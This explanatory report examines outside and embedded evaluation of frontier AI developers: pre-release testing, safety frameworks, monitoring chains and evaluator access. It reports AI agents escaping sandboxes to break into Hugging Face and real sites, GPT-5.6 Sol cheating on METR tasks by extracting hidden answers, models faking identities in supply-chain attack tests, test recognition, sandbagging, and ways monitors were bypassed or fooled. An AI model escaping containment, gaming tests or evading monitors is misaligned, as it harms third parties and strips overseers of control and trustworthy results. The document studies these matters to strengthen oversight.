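# Third-party checkpoints and embedded evaluators in the oversight of frontier AI developers

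## Why outsiders are asked to check frontier AI developers

Frontier AI developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models. The best known are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Each tests its own models for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems or helping someone build a biological weapon, and largely decides for itself what safeguards those abilities require. Under third-party oversight, a person or organisation outside the company does some of this checking too. This third-party evaluator may test a model shortly before release or examine how the company trains and guards its models. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access to its internal systems, staff and documents.

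Outside checks are common in other industries. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) that AI systems face less rigorous outside scrutiny than consumer products, company accounts or the food supply. Inspectors work on the premises in nuclear power, banking and meat production, and Charnock, Williams and colleagues want AI companies to follow that precedent in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026). Their case depends on when risks arise in a model's life and how little of that life outsiders can observe.

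### The life of a model

A model begins with pretraining, in which the developer trains a neural network to predict an enormous body of text and other data. Outsiders normally see nothing of this stage, but in November 2026 OpenAI published its internal figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing hardly any difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, followed by a large jump to GPT-6.2. If so, nearly all of OpenAI's progress up to late 2025 came from later stages. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the pattern is an artefact of the measurement. Either way, people who could test only the finished products had no direct way to tell which stage the gains came from.

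Later training turns the pretrained network into a usable assistant or agent (a model that carries out tasks on its own, using tools such as a web browser). Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens behaviour that earns a high score. The model makes these attempts in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers meant to keep its actions from reaching the outside world. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies most on sandboxes and monitoring at this stage because this is when it is least sure of the model's alignment (whether the model reliably does what its developers intend).

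During training the developer also saves copies of the model. Engineers call each saved copy a "checkpoint", and Charnock and colleagues use the word this way when they describe outsiders testing "model checkpoints". In policy discussions, a checkpoint is more often a moment when somebody must carry out an assessment. From here on, a saved copy is a *model snapshot*, and an *evaluation checkpoint* is a set point in a model's life when an outside assessment is due.

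Internal deployment usually comes next. Employees start to use the model for their own work, which increasingly includes research on its successors. This may happen well before the public hears of the model, and some models are never deployed externally. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model is deployed internally and another before it is deployed externally. An internal Safety Advisory Group may examine the decision, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees the process, so everyone involved belongs to the organisation under review.

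Outsiders have traditionally become involved only around the time of a model's release. Charnock and colleagues describe most outside tests as running through an external interface, where the evaluator sends the model inputs and studies its outputs. Evaluators can learn a good deal this way about what a model can do, but very little about how the company monitors the model's behaviour on its own machines or what permissions it gives the model there. After release, anyone can probe the product, but only the developer has the full record of how people use it. The developer also keeps changing the model and the software around it, so an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, as Brundage and colleagues warn.

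Outsiders therefore see the most at the end of the process, after the developer has made many of the important decisions. Arrangements made in 2026 have begun to change this. For example, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that the assessors OpenAI signed agreements with in November are due to receive snapshots, source code and training data.

### What developers publish about themselves

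For the stages that outsiders cannot observe, the public depends on the developers' own documents. There are three main kinds.

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which capabilities call for which safeguards. Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's the Preparedness Framework. According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the non-profit AI evaluator METR, the early frameworks set conditions for halting development or deployment if safeguards fell short. These conditions have since loosened. OpenAI amended its framework in 2025 to let it relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without similar safeguards, according to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*. Anthropic rewrote its policy in early 2026, and thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that the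 new version is a plan the company can change at any time. The frameworks also commit only loosely to outside checks. Anthropic promises evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", and OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

A *system card* accompanies a model at release and describes its capabilities, its risks and the tests the developer ran. Samadi's *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* traces system cards to the model card, which began as a proposal for a short document stating a model's intended use and the data used to evaluate it. System cards can now run to hundreds of pages.

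A *risk report* covers a company's whole position and can include unreleased models. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example. Its section on misaligned models builds an argument from numbered claims. One is that the models are "very unlikely" to have severe misalignment that would show across all settings and that the company has failed to notice. The section then lists limitations, including the possibility that models recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes. It also contains a review of the assessment by Claude, Anthropic's own model. California and New York already require safety frameworks and system cards, and Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes also requiring developers to publish regular risk reports and engage independent evaluators.

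The weakness of all these documents is that the developer chooses what goes into them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, shifted his position on this within a year. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he described the company's system cards as documents that "aim for completeness" (quoted in Lockwood). By September he was arguing for embedded evaluators because, however long the documents grow, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, reads this as an admission that a longer document is not necessarily a more complete one. She argues, without accusing anyone of lying, that a company's account of its own incidents is incomplete because someone the company employs decides how much it covers.

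The documents have some value. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi finds that risk reports often contain things that are embarrassing to the companies or plainly alarming, which would be unlikely if they were pure publicity. He worries that a company could decide to game the exercise, since it is unclear who would determine what a report must contain or whether it was good enough. Comparing companies is of limited help because, as Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026) found in *Model cards...collect ‘em all?*, developers often test different things, and even when two report the same benchmark, they may have used different versions or settings.

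Brundage and colleagues argue that it would not be enough for developers to publish more, and their argument is probably the strongest one for bringing in outsiders. Much of the relevant detail is legitimately confidential because it would help competitors or attackers, and much of the rest takes an expert to interpret. Readers of a public document also cannot tell whether the company softened or withheld an unfavourable result. Somebody independent would have to examine the confidential material on the public's behalf and publish a conclusion, as a financial auditor does. But developers also have considerable influence over the timing, scope and publication of any assessment that draws on such material, so readers of an outsider's report can face the same problem to a lesser degree.

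### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026 OpenAI began training several research models that it did not intend to release. In July it ran cybersecurity tests on one of them, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. Agents running on this model escaped their isolated environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other AI developers. They were looking for a way to pass the tests, and they obtained a limited amount of private data. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's monitoring flagged suspicious activity on 19 July, and its investigators linked it to the intrusion the next day. OpenAI made its involvement public on 21 July, according to its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

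An evaluation just before release could not have prevented this incident, because the company had no plan to release the model. The damage happened during a safety test, and the failure lay as much in the company's containment, monitoring and communication between teams as in the model itself. An outsider who only sends questions to a finished model examines none of these safeguards. Brundage and colleagues had argued in January that a model can cause harm even if the company never deploys it externally, and this incident six months later was a clear example.

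It is harder to say whether an evaluator inside OpenAI would have caught the problem. In late May, an internal team observed agents exchanging unauthorised messages and reaching the internet. But the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp what this meant, and Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a company that missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The account of those early weeks also comes mainly from OpenAI, with some validation by security advisers who worked with it. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked two outside research groups to analyse the incident but limited them to the events of 7 to 13 July.

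In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) treats the episode as a warning to every developer, including his own company, Anthropic, because it had had similar but less severe incidents. He responded by promising embedded evaluators who would assess training pipelines and processes as well as completed models, and OpenAI soon made a similar pledge.

### Seeing, reporting and stopping

The team that noticed the agents in May saw the problem, but seeing it was not enough to stop it. An outside overseer can end up in the same position, so it helps to distinguish three powers. The power to *see* is access to the facts, such as a model's answers, the logs of its behaviour inside the company or the minutes of a meeting. The power to *report* is the ability to tell someone outside the company what the overseer has found, without needing the company's approval of the conclusion. The power to *stop*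 is the ability to prevent or delay a step, such as a training run or a release, until the developer has dealt with a concern.

Overseers can have any one of these without the others. An evaluator bound by a strict confidentiality agreement may see a great deal but report almost nothing. Independent researchers without special access may still report what they come across. Ball recalls that the public learned from such researchers, not from OpenAI, that the company's agents had used a dormant German wiki to coordinate with one another.

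The power to report on a model also does not include the power to stop its release. According to 80,000 Hours, safety testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether its Astra model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. This is a podcast's one-sentence summary of what was presumably a longer exchange, but it illustrates the difference. A critical report may still lead customers, journalists or legislators to act, but the evaluator does not control whether they do.

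Amodei compares embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, who sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. The objection seems right about the power to compel changes, which in banking comes from the state. Amodei borrowed the practice of placing evaluators inside the company, which lets them observe its work.

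At present, the power to stop AI development lies mostly with the developers themselves, who can also decide to start again. They do sometimes use this power. OpenAI has paused internal training and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to thezvi's reading of Anthropic's policy, those with a veto over large advances in capability include the chief executive, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

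### Structural choices

Overseers can direct these powers at quite different things. Much of what an evaluator examines is operational, for example whether a monitor catches misbehaving agents or whether a sandbox holds. A *structural choice* is a decision that shapes what a developer builds and how fast. Typical examples are:

- when to begin, delay or abandon a large training run;
- how much computing power to buy, and whether to design one's own chips;
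- how much of that computing power to spend on speeding up AI research itself;
- whether to let AI systems take over the work of building their successors.

The last of these leads towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems are used to build more capable AI systems and which, in its full form, involves no humans. All the examples are real. The policy advocate Nathan Calvin has listed conduct by Anthropic that includes $500 billion in computing deals, an in-house chip team, heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research, and the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, by thezvi, reproduces the list. Amodei has challenged parts of it.

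Operational and structural matters are not entirely separate. OpenAI acknowledges that its stricter evidence requirements slow its releases, so a demand for better safeguards can indirectly affect speed. But an evaluator could confirm that a company had followed all its own procedures during a training run without asking whether the run should have gone ahead. Amodei has described the job in roughly these terms, in a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, where he explains that embedded evaluators can check whether a company follows the practices it claims to. Writing about legislation two months later in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) listed embedded evaluators as one principle and put speed limits on recursive self-improvement and the pacing of the frontier under separate headings.

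## Testing by outsiders before a model is released

Outside evaluators usually get temporary access to a nearly finished model shortly before its release and report to the developer and often to the public. Governments have taken part from early on. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, began testing models before release in the winter of 2023–24, according to its own work log.

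### Who does the testing

AISI's American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Department of Commerce. Both institutes rely on voluntary agreements. The British government has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and the Canadian developer Cohere, all of which include a commitment to work with AISI. CAISI's predecessor agreed with Anthropic and OpenAI to test their models before and after release. The first result was a joint British and American test of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November 2024. According to FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation*, the institutes found that specially designed prompts could get the model to give answers its safeguards should have prevented.

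CAISI has also looked for ordinary security flaws. In July 2025 it found two in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that carries out tasks on a computer for its user. CAISI's team first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, and with less time it might have stopped there. After more work, the team combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking AI agents, and the resulting attack succeeded about half the time (OpenAI, *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*, 2025).

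Private organisations tend to specialise in one type of risk. METR measures the length of tasks that a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues a goal while hiding this from the people in charge. SecureBio tests whether a model could help someone misuse biology, and Irregular, a contractor, tests models' hacking ability. They get access through agreements with developers, and few laws yet require developers to grant it.

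The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, gives three reasons why developers bring in outsiders: to confirm the developer's own results, to test the model with different methods, or to supply expertise that the developer lacks. Developers choose the timing and depth of the work. No technical standards exist for these evaluations, which makes it hard to compare different evaluators' results.

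### One test from start to finish

METR (2026) describes both the terms and the results of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model from June 2026. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement. Because it would receive sensitive information, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report before publication. METR had accepted the same terms for an earlier model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

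For SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI supplied the final snapshot of the model and a "railfree" version, which has no filters around it and lacks the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. SecureBio asked both versions to get genetic sequences past the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. The version intended for launch refused. The railfree version reliably found a known method of evading one commercial screening system, although the method would be inconvenient to use in practice. Evaluators want a railfree version because a refusal does not show whether the model is capable of the task.

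METR accessed both versions through an API, the external interface that most outside tests use. It could also read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which the model works through a problem before it answers. This helps an evaluator tell a deliberate attempt to cheat from a mistake. OpenAI also gave METR updated answers to a questionnaire about risk and a guide to setting up its coding software. METR's list of what it received does not include the model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), its training data or access to OpenAI's internal systems.

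A short testing period can limit an evaluator as much as restricted access can. SecureBio had eight days with GPT-5.5, from 2 to 9 April 2026, and three of its experts spent about 22 hours talking with the model. SecureBio did not systematically test whether a determined user could get around the safeguards. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI agreed to five business days. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit but then received only four days, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that evaluators accept such terms because the companies have all the bargaining power.

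METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR uses the model's successes and failures to estimate its "50% time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person.

GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR therefore had to decide how to score the attempts in which it caught the model cheating, and the estimate depends almost entirely on that decision:

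| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure reliably |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats on a task might also have been able to complete it honestly, so counting every such attempt as a failure may understate its ability. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it did not do. Discarding them leaves no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

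METR still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research, based on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores. The conclusion may well be right, but it is less independent than it looks because OpenAI, the company being evaluated, supplied those scores.

OpenAI then reviewed the draft. The two sides had an informal understanding that OpenAI would check for confidential information, not approve the conclusions, and METR reports that it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that depended on non-public information. METR warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. It published the report on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited set of organisations, so the public could not respond to the findings before the launch.

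### What the UK institute found in 2026

AISI's cyber tests show how quickly results can change. In April, it reported on Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Some of the tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025.

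The other tests used cyber ranges, simulated networks in which the attacker has to chain many steps together. A range called The Last Ones has 32 steps and would take a person an estimated 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had a way in. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones, since the range had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms.

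AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted route for an attacker. It predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range, as Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports. In early December it announced that GPT-6.2 Astra had solved it in all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra had succeeded in every run it completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had not succeeded in any. The median run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026).

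The result has important limits. AISI switched off the models' safeguards, and the range had automated protection but no people or AI systems responding to the attack. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre, quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities*, cautioned that the test did not show that a model could evade a capable security team. However, AISI believes the models can probably do more than they showed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the contractor Irregular, adds some evidence from real software. It describes how the model found an unknown flaw in a widely used database system and wrote a working attack for it.

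AISI had tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, but the public learned the results two weeks after the model went on sale, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. OpenAI responded that it had released the model with stricter safeguards against dangerous cyber requests. Zero Energy tested what the model can do without safeguards, so the results don't show how well those safeguards work.

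### When tests could take place

Almost all of these tests took place in the last days or weeks before a release. Evaluation checkpoints could also occur at several other points in a model's lifecycle.

Before there is a model to test, an outsider could review the developer's training plan, including what the developer expects the model to be able to do and which results would make it stop training. This would also be a good time to examine the developer's own tests, since the Frontier Model Forum notes that reviews of test design are most valuable while the design can still change.

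An outsider could test successive snapshots of a model during training, which might reveal a dangerous ability while the developer can still easily change course. But later training can make the results out of date. AISI received a newer snapshot of Mythos Preview after its April report on the model. The newer snapshot solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, up from 3, and solved a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts, where the earlier one had always failed. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* concludes that a model can become notably more capable without any new release.

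A checkpoint before internal deployment would cover models that the developer never intends to sell, such as the one involved in the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The timing is right, but OpenAI runs the evaluation itself. Outside evaluators would need to receive the model earlier than most do now, and any delay would hold up the company's own researchers as well as its customers.

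After release, evaluators can test the product that people use, with its safeguards on. SecureBio did this with GPT-5.6 Sol once the model was in limited release. The model refused 66% of high-risk biological prompts, while the best models refuse more than 90%, and it answered 99% of the safe ones. The results were useful, but the first organisations already had access by then. Testing after release is best suited to catching changes and cannot replace testing the safeguards beforehand.

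### When the test causes the harm

A realistic hacking test needs working tools, a believable target and a model with its safeguards off. In July 2026, this combination led to real attacks during tests run by outside organisations.

In one case, Irregular set OpenAI models a capture-the-flag exercise and told them they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the environment connected. The fictional target shared its name with a real website. A model broke into the real site through a basic security flaw, then found and used login credentials there, apparently treating the site as part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident in August and added that Irregular had reported related incidents with other developers' models in the same environment.

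Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three real organisations during the company's own cyber evaluations. The cause was again a misconfiguration that left a third party's testing environment open to the internet, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

AISI also had an incident, between 25 and 28 July, but it had deliberately given its agents internet access so that they could download tools, as a human attacker would. It told them which simulated networks they could attack but gave no explicit rules for using the internet. Agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 runs, according to Civil Service World's *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, and Anthropic's Mythos 5 was responsible for most of it. GPT-5.6 Sol reused an access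 token for the code-hosting site GitHub that another developer's agent had left in public view. AISI's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quotes, counts 19 unauthorised actions and states that the attempts failed and caused no known harm. The institute did not detect the activity until the third day after the evaluation began, and then contained it within about an hour.

AISI has since restricted internet access in its tests and added monitoring that can stop an agent in real time. It is also reviewing its designs so that containment does not depend on the model's restraint, as SecurityBrief UK reports. OpenAI promised to review how it approves the riskier outside tests. Anthropic temporarily halted external cyber evaluations, according to its August 2026 post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. The pause was a reasonable response to the break-ins, but while it lasted outsiders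 could not check one of the most dangerous abilities of Anthropic's models. It also shows that a developer can end voluntary access at short notice.

### Models that recognise a test

One way to avoid such accidents is to simulate the internet too. AISI did this when it tested GPT-6 Astra before release for unauthorised supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants malicious code in software that the real target relies on. The model created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts to dispute accurate security reviews. According to Help Net Security, GPT-5.5 never completed an attack and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of its runs, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29.2%. When AISI reworded the task to limit it to a list of local systems, the model still occasionally attacked simulated targets outside that list.

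OpenAI's own tests gave the opposite result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes the model as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. Both OpenAI's and AISI's results can be correct, because a model may behave well on ordinary programming work and badly in a hacking exercise. AISI's figure also counts completed attacks, so some of the difference may reflect GPT-6 Astra's greater skill as well as any greater willingness to attack. A reader who had only OpenAI's results would think much better of the model, which is a good argument for letting outsiders choose their own tests.

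AISI names simulation awareness as the main limitation of its results. The model may have noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial and changed its behaviour, which could distort the results in either direction. It might behave better than usual if it inferred that it was being watched, or treat an attack as harmless if it inferred that the targets were imaginary. AISI considers it possible that GPT-6 Astra would attempt the same thing outside a simulation, but the test cannot show whether it would.

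Tests that a capable model cannot recognise are difficult to build. In another experiment, AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox and tried to hide where it was. The agent named the institute and identified one of its human operators. According to NPR, OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam has warned that the field is losing the ability to evaluate models when they believe nobody is watching.

Some researchers draw a less bleak conclusion from the evidence so far. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, told NPR that there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not cheat in pursuit of long-term goals. METR found GPT-5.6 Sol's open misbehaviour somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch the model cheating and hiding its misconduct, it would probably also have caught something worse. METR would worry more if a future model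 showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. It says a traditional pre-release test cannot rule this out, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

### How much a pass should reassure anyone

Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of models have some dangerous property. A hypothetical test catches 80% of these models and raises a false alarm for 10% of the others.

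Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous. The test catches 40 of them and passes the other 10. Of the 950 safe models, it wrongly flags 95 and passes 855. In total 865 models pass, and 10 of these are dangerous, so the risk that remains after a pass is

(0.05 × 0.20) / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.90) ≈ 1.2%.

The test has cut the risk from 5% to about a quarter of that.

Suppose many of the dangerous models recognise the test and behave well during it, so it catches only 20% of them. Then 40 of the 50 dangerous models pass, along with the same 855 safe ones. The chance that a model that passes is dangerous is 40 out of 895, or about 4.5%. It was 5% before the test, so a pass provides almost no information.

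A safe model and a dangerous model that hides its abilities can both pass the same test. To know how much to trust a pass, the developer needs a separate estimate of how often the test catches the dangerous kind. One way to get this estimate is to train some models to conceal an ability and count how many of them evaluators catch. AISI has used such an exercise to compare ten methods of detecting sandbagging, where a model deliberately performs below its ability. These exercises help only to the extent that the trained models resemble the ones that would cause trouble in practice.

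Running more tests does not always solve the problem. If a second test also caught 80% of dangerous models, and its errors were independent of the first test's, passing both would reduce the risk to about 0.3%. But a model that recognises the first test may well recognise the second, in which case passing the second adds very little evidence of safety. The starting risk also matters. If 30% of models were dangerous instead of 5%, a pass on the original test would still leave a risk of about 9%.

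A bad result is more informative. In the original example, a model that fails the test has about a 30% chance of being dangerous, six times the starting figure. A bad result on a test of ability can be even stronger evidence, because a model that breaks into a network has shown that it can do so under those conditions. A model that does not break in may lack the skill, may have been given too little time or computing power by the evaluator, or may have deliberately underperformed. It therefore makes sense for a developer to treat a bad result as a reason to delay a release, but a pass as only one piece of evidence that the model is safe.

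## How an embedded evaluator works inside a company

An evaluator has to examine a developer's machines and the people who run them to find out whether the developer would notice a model misbehaving on those machines. Charnock and colleagues propose that embedded evaluators normally work in the developer's offices, with access comparable to that of staff who do similar risk assessments or, for some questions, that of senior alignment researchers. The proposal dates from September 2026 and had only two short placements to draw on, at Anthropic and OpenAI, so much of it is still untested.

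### Why being inside might help

The best evidence comes from METR's placement at Anthropic. Anthropic monitored only traffic that its software labelled as coming from Claude Code, its coding tool. METR's evaluator found that changing one environment variable (a setting that a program reads when it runs) changed the label and let an agent's activity bypass the monitoring. METR described the flaw as "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. Someone testing the model through an API would have had no reason to come across it, because the flaw was in the software between the model and the monitor.

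Anthropic could in principle have built a copy of its monitoring system for a remote tester, but the tester would have had to trust that the copy matched the original, which keeps changing as the company adds tools, permissions and models. Charnock and colleagues also argue that a developer can safely show more to someone inside the building. Remote access to a model's weights or inner workings often requires credentials sent over the internet, and an attacker who obtained them might be able to copy the weights or remove safety controls. The same access carries less risk on a company laptop in a supervised room.

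This is mainly an argument for deep access, which physical presence can provide. The authors accept that an evaluator could in theory work remotely with a remote employee's access, and that a developer can supply model snapshots through an ordinary API. Presence therefore seems most valuable for examining live systems and the people who operate them, and least valuable for testing the model alone. It also saves time after an incident, because an evaluator who already has an account and a signed agreement can start investigating while a newcomer would still be negotiating terms.

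### The three areas to examine first

Charnock and colleagues organise their proposal around seven design questions, beginning with what an evaluator should examine. They recommend starting with the developer's internal use of its own models, because agents inside the company may have fewer restrictions than public products and may be able to access model weights or launch training runs. At a minimum, they want evaluators to examine three areas of this internal use: the monitoring of agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and model alignment. Starting with a narrow scope is easier, but it leaves out other important matters, such as how well the company protects its weights from theft. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to cover these too, and think this work can proceed at the same time.

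On monitoring, the evaluator asks whether the company would detect harmful behaviour by an internal agent and bring it to a reviewer in time to prevent serious harm. The answer depends on how much of the agents' activity the monitors cover, how reliably they flag the harmful part, and what happens to a flag afterwards. Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of harmful actions occur in monitored traffic, that the monitors flag 80% of those, and that 90% of these flags reach a person. Then only

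0.95 × 0.80 × 0.90 ≈ 68%

of harmful actions ever reach a reviewer. Some will arrive too late, because monitors often run after the event. A company could truthfully publish the 95% figure and still miss almost a third of the problem.

Figures exist for parts of this chain. OpenAI reported that its monitoring missed less than 0.1% of traffic in a study of its internal coding agents. But the monitors that read models' chains of thought did not run on the cybersecurity tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in. Anthropic found that its training monitors reliably caught about 90% of known reward hacks, which are tricks for earning a high score without doing the task properly. When a model could read the monitor's reasoning and repeatedly rewrite a detected hack, about 40% of the hacks fell below the severity threshold, although Anthropic considers that test unrealistically hard. It also acknowledges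 that it has not extensively evaluated the later stages, in which software summarises flags and people review them.

Charnock and colleagues suggest that an evaluator check such claims by sending traffic through the live system to see whether the monitors detect it, and by trying to fool the monitors directly. The evaluator could also read the rules that assign traffic to stronger or cheaper monitors, and trace past flags to see how many a filter discarded before anyone read them.

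Permissions and security controls matter most when monitoring fails, so an evaluator checks whether an agent that misbehaves unnoticed could still do serious damage. Some of the evidence is in records, such as lists of each agent's tools and credentials, approvals for extra permissions, and the criteria for deciding which agents need a sandbox. Anthropic reports that only some of its internal agents run in one. The rest comes from attacking the controls. An evaluator could instruct a capable model to break out of a working sandbox, then see whether and how quickly anyone notices. Supporting services need testing too, since OpenAI's agents escaped in July through a vulnerable package proxy, a service that supplies software to isolated machines.

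As far as Charnock and colleagues know, nobody has yet tried an embedded assessment of this area. Developers may be reluctant to share sandbox settings and access rules because an attacker could use them. After cyber tests in July led to real break-ins, an evaluator who encourages a model to escape would need a second layer of containment in case it succeeds.

Model alignment raises the questions of whether a model stays aligned throughout its life and whether the techniques that keep it aligned will still work on more capable models. The finished model can be a poor guide to the first question, because signs of scheming may grow during training and then disappear from view once the model learns to express its reasoning innocuously or stops writing it down. During one stage of training for OpenAI's o3, for example, the rate at which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from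 2% to over 20%. An evaluator with snapshots from several points in a training run could spot such a trend and examine the data and tasks that came just before it. The evaluator could also check whether a random sample of training tasks rewards cheating.

Mistakes in training are another reason to look at internal records. Anthropic disclosed that a technical error made rewards in 8% of reinforcement learning episodes depend partly on the model's chain of thought. This could teach a model to write reasoning that earns a reward, which would make the chain of thought less reliable as evidence of what the model is doing.

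Evaluators will find it harder to establish whether today's techniques will work on future models. Anthropic's automated evaluations failed to detect severe misalignment in "Hacker-Opus", a reward-seeking model the company had trained, even though the model was strongly inclined to take part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. Charnock and colleagues propose that evaluators stress-test new techniques independently and ask the company's alignment researchers whether they expect current techniques to remain reliable for three, six and twelve months. The interviews would produce forecasts from people whose employer has a strong interest in the answer. The stress tests would provide better evidence, but they require a lot of computing power and evaluators as skilled as the company's senior researchers.

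### Gathering the evidence

Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators draw on a company's systems, staff and documents, since each can expose gaps in the others. For example, a policy might require someone to review every serious flag within a day, while the engineer responsible says nobody does this at weekends. The evaluator could then check the logs to see whether flags raised at weekends were reviewed on time.

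Each source has drawbacks. Live tests can trigger false alarms or disrupt the company's work. The developer could label the evaluator's traffic so staff can filter out the resulting alerts, but then the test would not show how staff respond to an alert they believe is real. Employees may speak more cautiously around an evaluator, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluator cannot see. Documents often contain personal or unrelated information that lawyers have to remove first.

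Under the proposal, developers would grant requests for relevant information by default and give a specific reason for any refusal. The company would still decide, but the evaluator would at least know what was withheld and why.

### How long an assessment lasts and when it happens

An assessment can run for a fixed period, last until the evaluators have answered an agreed set of questions, or continue indefinitely. A fixed period is the easiest to plan, but somebody has to choose it before the evaluators know how complicated the systems are, and the deadline discourages them from investigating unexpected findings near the end. A flexible period avoids these problems but can lead to disputes about when the evidence is sufficient.

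Charnock et al. recommend that evaluators be present continuously so that they can follow changes to the company's systems and check whether fixes have worked. But this ties up scarce people, and evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may become reluctant to criticise them. Charnock et al. suggest that the evaluators' colleagues outside the company periodically review the findings.

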